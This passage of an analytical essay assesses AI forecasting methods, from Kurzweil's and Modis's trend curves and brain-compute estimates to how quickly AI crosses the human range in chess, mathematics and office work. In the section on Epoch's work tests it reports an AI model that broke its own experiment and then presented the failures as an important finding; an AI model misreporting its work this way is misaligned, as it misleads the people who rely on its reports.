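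His forecasts are a better test of the method. In one of the most successful, he fitted a curve to data on AIDS deaths in the United States up to 1988, when some people feared for the survival of the species. He projected that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all deaths in the late 1990s, and the figures up to 1998 followed his curve closely. A chart of world energy from the same decade was less accurate. It showed natural gas replacing oil as coal declined, but coal kept its share at the expense of gas.

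Modis also extended the list of cosmic milestones using both an exponential and an S-curve. The exponential gave a new milestone in 2009, others in 2015 and 2018, one every six days by 2022, and infinite change within another year. The S-curve put the next milestone in 2033. Infinite change did not happen, which is a clear failure for the exponential. The other predictions are harder to score. Modis counted no new milestones in a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, but someone else could reasonably nominate the AI systems of the 2020s.

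### The internet forecast

The internet is a clearer case, because counting users takes less judgment than counting milestones. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) reported that 68% of Americans were online, that growth was slowing everywhere, and that the boom years were over. In the 2012 chapter, he wrote that US use had already reached the ceiling of his S-curve, at 72% of the population. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, also described US use as having leveled off, at about 75%.

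By 2023 the figure was 93%, according to Our World in Data numbers quoted in *America's Internet Plateau* (2026). About three quarters of the people who would have stayed offline under Modis's ceiling had gone online. Use did eventually flatten. In a survey report, Pew Research Center found almost no change since 2016 and explained that some groups had hardly any non-users left. Modis was right that growth would stop but wrong about the level, which an S-curve fit is supposed to estimate.

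He expected a new S-curve to begin after about a decade of slow growth, which makes his forecast nearly impossible to refute. He also concedes most of Kurzweil's argument, because a ceiling that the next curve can exceed does not limit the trend as a whole.

Other forecasters avoid the problem by assuming the ceiling. Asymco's *On the future of the internet and everything* (2014) plotted the ratio of the world's internet users to non-users on a logarithmic scale, found a nearly straight line, and extended it a few years ahead. This method assumes a ceiling of 100% of the population, which is sensible for internet use. Nobody has a comparable limit for the price of computing, let alone for intelligence.

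Kurzweil dismissed the whole example, arguing that the number of people doing anything is bound to level off and that communication should be measured in bits per dollar. He has a point, but it limits his law to measures that can keep growing, so the law cannot predict how many people will use a technology or what share of the economy it will take over.

### Jumps and dead stops

A trend can also break suddenly. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the research group AI Impacts searched 38 technological trends for large jumps. A single event counted as a large jump if it brought more progress than another century of the old trend would have and was clearly outside any plausible extension of that trend. The group found ten such events, and five more that each brought between 10 and 100 years of progress at once.

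The atomic bomb is the most dramatic example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

Trends averaged one large jump per thousand years. At that rate, the chance of one during a 20-year forecast is about 2%. The group had deliberately looked at trends in which people suspected jumps, so the rate for technology in general should be lower. But most of the jumps came after 1800, so a rate averaged over ancient history may be too low for modern times. Jumps were also much more common in features such as the size of ships than in measures of overall performance. This fits Farmer and Lafond's results, since they studied costs and found little evidence of extreme errors. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had a substantial jump.

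Changes in speed were more common than large jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should stop using the old growth rate.

Some trends stopped. The Egyptians raised the record for the tallest structure from 13 meters to 146.5 meters with five pyramids in about a century, and nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. Ships are an even better example because their growth was close to hyperbolic. The size of British warships followed a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Shortly before then, Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money, never filled its cargo holds,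 and was eventually used to lay telegraph cable. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

Airliners stopped getting faster after the first generation of jets in the late 1950s. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it. Too few passengers would pay for more speed, even though physics allowed it. A Soviet missile had flown at about 11,000 miles an hour in 1957. Modis expects the same to happen to computing when people no longer want more of it. He has no evidence for where that point lies, and there may be far more demand for machines that can do people's work than there was for supersonic flights. Still, his argument shows why room for improvement under the laws of physics, which Kurzweil relies on, is not enough to keep a trend going.

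### From the quantity to what it makes possible

Every test so far has concerned a measurable quantity, such as price or speed. The argument about AI also requires inferring what computers will be able to do from the amount of computing, and a forecaster can get that inference wrong even after predicting the amount correctly.

Sometimes a theory connects the two. Until 1957 the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was by airplane. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can only cover that distance if it starts out at roughly 7,000 knots. Rockets were improving faster than airplanes. Grace points out that someone who followed both trends could have predicted that the time needed to deliver a weapon would fall suddenly once rockets were fast enough to get across. Between Moscow and New York, it fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

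A theory can also mislead. Superconductors are materials that conduct electricity without resistance. Physicists thought the leading theory ruled them out at temperatures above about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 researchers found one that worked at over 90.

Even a perfect forecast of processor speed can miss most of the improvement in computing, because algorithms improve too. In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. In 2003 it took about one minute, which is 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

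Kurzweil used the example to show that software improves exponentially too, and he agrees that fast hardware is necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence. Vinge, who also replied to Modis, said the critical question was how much computation and what software would be enough. Physics gave the speed the missile needed in advance, but no such theory exists for intelligence, and most forecasters who wanted a number have taken it from the human brain.

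## What does the computing power of the brain predict?

Forecasters turned to the brain because it was the only example of general intelligence they could study. If they knew how many operations it performs per second, they could extend the trend in computer hardware to find the year it would reach that number. To conclude that human-level AI would arrive around then, they also had to assume that the right software would soon follow.

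The roboticist Hans Moravec had some evidence for this assumption. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI had improved at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. He measured their speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). With 1 MIPS a robot could follow a white line, and with 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Programs could read printed text well at around 10 MIPS, and past 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

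### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did something similar. By his account, the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. The programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

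In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier estimate of 10^13, which he got by scaling by the number of neurons instead of by size. He supported the higher, size-based estimate with Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a computer about a thirtieth as powerful as his estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction independently, and one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible if Deep Blue had been ten times weaker, so the comparison hardly tests his estimate.

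Moravec expected computers with this power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He thought the price mattered because nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what any person can do.

In 2001 Kurzweil counted connections instead, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection. This gave 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, which he expected $1,000 to buy by about 2023. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book, he used 10^16 for a machine that reproduces what each brain region does, and kept the date of about 2023. Simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10^19. In 2024 he lowered his estimate to 10^14, the same as Moravec's.

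### Carlsmith's four methods

Joe Carlsmith conducted the most thorough review of such estimates, consulting more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any task the brain can do, given the right software. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to build a bridge, although a better design might need far fewer.

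Carlsmith's first method, which he trusted most, counts the signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron affects another. He thought a neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, that comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Working out when each neuron should fire takes a similar amount of computation. He thought learning would probably fit in the range too, but was less sure.

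The second method scales up from one part of the brain, as Moravec did. Carlsmith objected that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. For example, it anticipates motion and adapts to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as Moravec allowed. Scaling up from them gives 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. Carlsmith also scaled up from networks that recognize images, which gave 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, but he described some of the inputs as "very made-up".

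The third method starts from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so an ideal computer that erased bits as ordinary ones do could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second on the same power. The brain may not compute in that way, so this limit isn't strict. The fourth method infers computing power from how quickly the brain moves information. It produced figures from below 10^14 up to 3 × 10^17, but Carlsmith hadn't checked any of them.

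He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is less than 10%. In the full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he warned that his choice of experts may have favored low figures.

Carlsmith's main range for the brain's computing power covers a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. Computers would take about 13 years to cross that range if their power doubled every year, and about 27 years if it doubled every two years.

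### What $1,000 buys

Urban repeated Kurzweil's projection in 2015 and expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2025. In January 2025, Nvidia introduced a graphics card, the RTX 5080, at $999. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5080* specifications list 1,801 trillion AI operations per second, or 1.8 × 10^15. That figure is for very coarse four-bit arithmetic and assumes that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Specs* lists 56 trillion operations per second.

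| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | RTX 5080, four-bit arithmetic | RTX 5080, 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 1,800% | 56% |
| Carlsmith's best guess, 2020 | 10^15 | 180% | 5.6% |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | 18% | 0.56% |

Choosing a different card would hardly have changed the result. At the launch prices in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces RTX 5090 for $1,999, 5070 for $549*, the RTX 5090 and 5070 also offered 1,700 to 1,800 trillion AI operations per second per $1,000. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 would raise the figures by less than a factor of two.

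The projection was therefore wrong by a factor of about six on the most generous count and about 180 on the strictest. The generous count is closer to what Kurzweil meant, because he assumed that future machines would use a less demanding kind of arithmetic suited to neural networks. An error of a factor of six is also not unusual, because Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical error of a factor of 4.6 for forecasts of transistor prices 20 years ahead.

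Kurzweil's equation did worse than his round number. It makes the growth rate itself grow:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2025 this gives 5 × 10^16, about 28 times what the card could do even in four-bit arithmetic. The equation also implies that computing power per dollar would by then double in less than a year. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 revision of an AI forecast, uses a recent improvement of 35% to 60% a year, or a doubling every 1.5 to 2.3 years. Computing kept getting cheaper, but its rate of improvement did not keep rising as Kurzweil's law predicted.

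The price of the same card has since risen, reaching $2,000 by late October 2026, according to *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (Stockton, 2026). TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices in general had risen 35% in three months. At $2,000 a card, $1,000 buys about 9 × 10^14 four-bit operations per second. So on the generous count, $1,000 of hardware matched Carlsmith's best guess in early 2025 and fell slightly below it again in 2026.

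None of this slowed AI much, because the leading systems run in data centers, not on $1,000 machines. Millions of people share these data centers, and each pays for a small part of the computing time. Moravec was wrong to think that AI would have to wait until a whole artificial brain was cheap.

### From running a brain to training one

Comparisons like Moravec's and Kurzweil's concern the computing power needed to run a finished system, but training one takes far more. An image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions took about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

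In 2020, Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra based a forecast on how much computation it would take to train a human-level system. She weighted several estimates of that amount taken from biology, her "biological anchors". She then projected how fast AI developers' effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) would grow, and looked for the year in which it would be enough for such a training run. The median was about 2050, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

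The lifetime anchor treats growing up as the training run. A person reaches the age of about 32 after 10^9 seconds. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, that comes to

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

The neural-network anchors are instead based on a network that needs about as much computation per second as a brain but learns from an enormous number of examples, as today's AI systems do. The total training computation is the network's computation per second, multiplied by the length of each example in seconds and by the number of examples. If the system has to wait an hour to learn whether it did well, each example takes 3,600 times as much computation as one that lasts a second. Cotra therefore made separate estimates for short, medium and long tasks.

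The evolution anchor is the highest. It counts the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that lived while evolution was producing humans. More than 90% of this total comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms.

The lifetime figure is the easiest to check. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took a few times 10^23 FLOP to train, slightly less than one lifetime. Google's PaLM had passed one lifetime by April 2022. Training its 540 billion parameters on 780 billion word fragments, at about six operations per parameter for each fragment, took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. By June 2025, Longterm Wiki counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* quotes, in a footnote, estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4.5 above 10^26, more than a hundred lifetimes.

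PaLM was not AGI, so 10^24 FLOP was not enough with the methods of 2022. Carlsmith's full range for the brain gives a lifetime total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-4.5 passed the top of that range in 2025. Cotra had given the lifetime anchor little weight. A baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and a child learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs.

### Yudkowsky's objection

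Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Cotra in a fictional dialogue in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use computation too differently for such comparisons to predict when AGI will arrive. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought the number of operations was no better a guide, because the number a task needs depends on the method, and nobody yet knew which method would produce AGI.

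The history of software supports him on this. In Kurzweil's own production-planning example, better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of about 43,000 in fifteen years, which is larger than the ratio between the top and bottom of Carlsmith's main range.

One answer is that biology can at least set an upper limit on the computation needed for human-level intelligence, even if machines don't work the way brains do. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error alone, so a search on the same scale should be enough to produce it again, and engineers with some understanding of the problem should need less. Carlsmith also used his estimates as upper limits.

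The evolution anchor is a weaker upper bound on the computation needed for human-level AI than it seems. Lin points out in *Biological Anchors external review* that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that includes a human-level system and can be searched efficiently by a computer. The anchor also counts only the computation done by nervous systems, whereas rerunning evolution would require simulating the environment where animals lived and competed. Evolution may also have been lucky, in which case a rerun could need more computation. Even a sound upper bound would give only a latest date for human-level AI, and only if computing power kept growing until then.

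Yudkowsky also expected AGI well before 2050. He reasoned that if current methods were going to take that long, researchers would probably find better ones first. This part of his argument does not depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power.

### Which inputs proved wrong

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast. He found that she had been close on spending and the price of computing but had greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. She assumed their efficiency would rise about 30% a year, and it rose about 200%. Together with some smaller errors, this led her to forecast that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, when it grew about 10.7-fold.

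Cotra's main evidence on algorithms came from a study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers cut the computation needed to match one 2012 program by a factor of 44, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. Cotra chose a lower rate for her model, partly because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a human-level system that nobody has built. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her model. The blogger Nostalgebraist had criticized her for that, although his main complaint was that she simply assumed Moore's law would continue.

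The growth rate affected the forecast date more than the estimate of the brain's computing power did. Alexander puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold in less than 12. A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by less than two years at the slower rate and by about one year at the faster.

*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* revises a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which built on Cotra's and predicted that AI would be able to automate the whole economy by about 2040. Faster growth in effective compute brought the date forward to late 2034. Projecting from what AI could already do had a larger effect, moving the date to 2032 even without the first change. This projection started from a guess that the systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and it lowered the computation needed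 for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. With both changes, and some allowance for slower growth as money runs short, the result was about 2030. The post describes the 2.5% as a rough guess, but researchers can test a guess about existing AI systems more easily than one about neurons.

Alexander defended the anchors themselves by noting that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. He added that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized system that learns from tasks lasting hours or days, barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that a method which takes nematodes seriously is unrealistic, so a sensible average is no reason to trust it. This is a fair criticism of averaging, but it does not show that the middle anchor was wrong.

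Alexander and the reply to him also disagree about whether a new method has overturned the forecast, as Yudkowsky expected one would. Since 2024, developers have improved their models partly by letting them compute for longer before they answer. GPT-5 took only about two and a half times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about 100 times as much as the one before. The reply to Alexander counts this shift as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, but Alexander thinks it was too small to explain the forecast's error.

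All these verdicts compare Cotra's date with newer forecasts, because AGI had not arrived when Alexander wrote. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, accept that trends in computing power help predict progress in AI. They add that none of the field's AGI forecasts have come due, so nobody can yet measure how reliable the methods are.

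### Hardware as a precondition

Moravec was right that AI would improve as researchers got more computing power, and that the 2020s would be an important decade. He also foresaw that large computers "at the factory" would learn from huge sets of examples, and that their owners would copy the results to many smaller machines. He made these predictions by paying close attention to hardware, and few people in 1998 described modern AI so well.

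But matching the brain's estimated speed did not produce human-level AI. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, above the top of Carlsmith's main range for the brain, and nobody knew how to make it think like a person. Better algorithms can also lower the speed required, so no particular speed is strictly necessary.

The method's dates also vary too much to be very useful. According to the AI Futures Project, Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive in 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both predicted the late 2020s. Cotra's more careful calculation gave a date more than twenty years after theirs. If AGI arrives before 2030, Kurzweil will have been right about the date despite being wrong about the $1,000 computer, largely because companies were willing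 to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run.

A single figure for the brain's computing power also doesn't predict which abilities machines will gain first. Computers learned to write essays and prove theorems before any robot could get around an unfamiliar house as well as a cat. Moravec's scale, on which a 100-MIPS robot was about equal to a housefly, suggests that machines would match simple animals first, then more complex ones, and reach human reasoning last.

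## Do machines linger at human level or pass it quickly?

Yudkowsky uses a drawing to make the best-known argument that machines will pass human ability soon after reaching it. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he draws the scale of intelligence as people see it in everyday life, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He then draws a longer scale, on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end and the line continues to the right. He argues that the gap between the idiot and Einstein looks large to us because we deal socially only with other people.

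In his 2014 book, Bostrom compared AI to a train that is unlikely to stop at the human station. Urban redrew the scale of intelligence in his blog post, and he expected an AI that had just reached the level of the village idiot to become smarter than Einstein almost at once.

The argument relies on the fact that human brains all have the same parts in much the same arrangement, so only a small difference in design can separate Einstein from an ordinary person. One reader, in a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias (*Did Hofstadter explain the remark?*), thought Yudkowsky had understated the point, because even a mouse has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. But the comparison with mice works better as an objection. If a mouse and Einstein have similar designs, then small differences in design can produce enormous differences in ability, and the similarity of human brains is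 a poor guide to how much people differ in ability. Another reader didn't accept that intelligence is a single quantity.

The time a machine spends in the human range (T) is the width of that range (W) divided by the machine's speed of improvement (v). Yudkowsky's drawing concerns only W, and nobody knows how to convert differences between brains into years of engineering. But researchers can measure T directly for particular skills.

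### Chess took 49 years and image recognition took three

AI Impacts has estimated this time for several skills.

| Skill | Starting level | Final level | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner | superhuman | about 49 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | beginner | superhuman | over 30 years |
| Go | beginner | superhuman | over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | beginner | high professional | about 20 years |
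| Image classification | untrained person | trained person | 3 years |

Chess fits Yudkowsky's drawing badly. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), programs played like human beginners almost as soon as they could play. They then took about 49 years to become superhuman, and by 2020 they had improved for another 11. Crossing the human range, which the drawing shows as a short stretch, therefore took about four fifths of the history of computer chess up to that year.

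The range of human chess skill is also wide when measured by results. Under the Elo rating system, a player who is d points stronger than an opponent is expected to score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one. Human ratings start at around 800, and Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives Kasparov's rating when he lost to Deep Blue as 2795. The difference is about 2,000 points, which means odds of about 100,000 to one. Programs crossed this range at an average of about 40 points a year.

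Computers became exponentially faster during those decades, but ratings rose at a roughly steady rate. Better programs also contributed. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30% to 50% of recent progress to hardware and the rest to algorithms. The programs tested were already superhuman, so the split may have been different earlier.

The large differences between skills probably have several causes. People hold competitions in games that separate strong players from weak ones, so games like chess have a wide range of human ability. Nearly everyone is good at recognizing objects, so the gap between an untrained person and a trained one is smaller. The image test also used a trained person as its upper benchmark, whereas chess programs had to beat a world champion.

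Another difference is that chess programs entered the human range at the beginning of their history, when computers were slow, while image programs entered it only after decades of work on computer vision, when they had much more computing power.

Finally, the resources available to AI now grow much faster. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), estimates that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Over 49 years, that comes to a factor of about 400 million. The report puts the current growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year, which would produce the same factor in less than nine years. If algorithms contributed as much to progress in chess as hardware did, the combined gain would take about 17 years at today's rate. The calculation is crude because some skills need far less extra computation than others.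 But it suggests that machines might now take one or two decades to master a skill as demanding as chess, which is faster than before but not "almost at once".

Some recent crossings have been faster than that. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players, so the models haven't yet crossed the whole human range.

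### Mathematics in 2026

AI moved quickly through the upper part of the range in mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult problems with known answers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped*, reports that AI solved 40% of them at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Latent Space reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version.

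Percentages understate such a gain, because a score cannot rise above 100%. A chess player whose score against a fixed opponent rose from 40% to 94% would have gained about 550 Elo points. Chess programs took more than 13 years, on average, to gain that many. AI made the equivalent gain on FrontierMath in about nine months. Chess ratings and FrontierMath scores measure different abilities, so this compares only the pace of improvement.

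Todd had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to solve problems with known answers and its ability to find anything new. But in May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known open question, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow in September and released hundreds of further results in October.

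On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate proof checkers had accepted it.

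AI went from solving a moderately famous open problem to solving the most famous one in exactly six months. If we rank mathematicians by the hardest problem they have solved, this progress covers most of the distance between a successful professional and the best mathematician in history.

These results differ in how much the machines did alone. According to a Quanta Magazine report summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof therefore shows what an expert and an AI can achieve together. The October results concern less famous problems, but they are better evidence of what AI can do by itself.

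Nobody yet knows how original the Riemann proof is. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that people valued the problem partly because they expected it to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. One number theorist said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so judging the proof's originality may take a while.

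Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams is less sure, and suggests that the ability to prove it may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. In that case, AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof, while tasks like planning a wedding have no comparable check.

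### The advantages of being digital

Another argument that machines will pass human level quickly doesn't require the human range to be narrow. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems, all of which grow with computing power. A machine with only human-level judgment would still have all six.

| Advantage | Already demonstrated | Still a prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of input and output | Language models take in several books in seconds | Equally fast interaction with the physical world |
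| Speed of thought | Developers can make the same model run faster | Doing years of human thinking in days across most fields |
| Memory | Models memorize large parts of the internet | A working memory that holds everything relevant to a large project |
| Independence from one computer | The same program can run on any sufficiently powerful machine | Systems that routinely move between computers in the middle of a task |
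| Exact copying | Companies run many identical copies at once | Copying workers along with a career's worth of experience |
| Shared experience | Developers train models on stored records and combine what parallel copies learn in training | Millions of working copies that constantly pool what each one learns |

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that customers can already make Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 run 2.5 times faster by paying double. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that the same model built a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Sharing experience is harder than the table may suggest, because a system that only watches recordings of another's decisions can draw the wrong lessons about what caused what.

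As computing gets cheaper, more copies of an AI system can be run for the same money. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of computing for a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued for five years, the money that now pays for one copy of a system would pay for about a thousand. For this reason, they consider it unlikely that AI will level off near human ability, at least if one counts groups of AI systems and not just individual ones.

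That conclusion seems right for tasks that more workers or more time can finish. It is weaker where success depends on judgment, because a thousand copies of the same model may all miss the same things. More advanced systems may also need much more computing power, which would use up some of the savings.

Digital systems have disadvantages too. Analog computation could in principle use less energy. The report cites an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep, compact ideas about the world because they can communicate only slowly. Machines that exchange vast amounts of data may have less need for such ideas, and so may never learn to form them. Training on human writing seems to give models some of these ideas, but the report leaves open whether that is enough.

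### Uneven ability

In 1988 Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and draughts more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that this was because evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard to us because we are not very good at it.

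Moravec's paradox concerns when machines enter the human range for a given skill, while Yudkowsky's drawing concerns how long they stay there. Chess programs entered that range almost immediately and stayed for half a century, but image programs entered late and left after three years. Machines may therefore quickly perfect a skill that they were slow to acquire.

Moravec was right to expect unevenness, but current models also have gaps within desk work, which is not quite the pattern he described. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI staff's own jobs. No model, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

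An earlier round, in October, used 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, data center research and planning research projects. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, its own workspace and one attempt without help. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or revised all of the work.

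The mistakes were unlike those of a human beginner. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A person who knew enough to run the experiment would probably have noticed the problem. Models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worst when they had to pick up a style from examples or decide what mattered.

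The result is strong evidence that success at mathematics does not carry over to office work, but it is weaker evidence that AI remains below human level. Epoch judges the work by the standard of a skilled specialist, and a typical person would fail many of the same tasks. Epoch had also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Removing tasks that AI has mastered tends to make the test understate what AI can do.

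Scores are also rising, though not for every developer. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November, up from Fable 5.1's 65% in October, if the two rounds are comparable. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, no better than its predecessor. Two Claude models analyzed a data center at the level of a contractor, but not of an employee.

Results on paid freelance work are similar, on a larger scale. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI's work on a real project, such as an architectural drawing or an animation, is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety, in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reports that the best score has risen sixfold since the index's release, from 2.5% to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. The professional still did better on about five projects in six.

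### Does "human level" have a date?

Experienced users disagree about whether AI has reached human level. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that AGI was here. About two months later, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called a newer model "almost" AGI. He counted a model as AGI only if it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He found that the newer model often performed at an expert level but was well behind people in some important areas. The definition used here is less demanding in one way, since it requires only the ability of a typical person, but it also covers cognitive tasks done away from a computer.

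More careful definitions would not remove the difficulty. Suppose that human work consists of ten skills, that machines enter the human range for a new skill every four years, and that they take three years to cross it. They pass the best people at the first skill in year 3 and at the tenth in year 39. For 36 years they are superhuman at some skills and not at others, even though they spend only three years in the human range for each. By the time they match a typical person at six of the ten, they have passed the best people at five.

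Real skills are not so tidy, but the example shows how both sides can be right, because machines can pass people quickly at each task and still take decades to pass them at everything. It also shows why the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, as Genewein and colleagues expect, and why there may never be a stage at which a machine resembles an ordinary person.

The date when machines reach human level at a skill depends on which person and which machine are compared. In chess, computers matched beginners from the start, and a supercomputer reached Kasparov's level in 1997. An ordinary desktop computer reached it in 2005, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. A forecast of "human-level AI" is therefore hard to score unless it specifies the tasks, the people, the price and the amount of help allowed.

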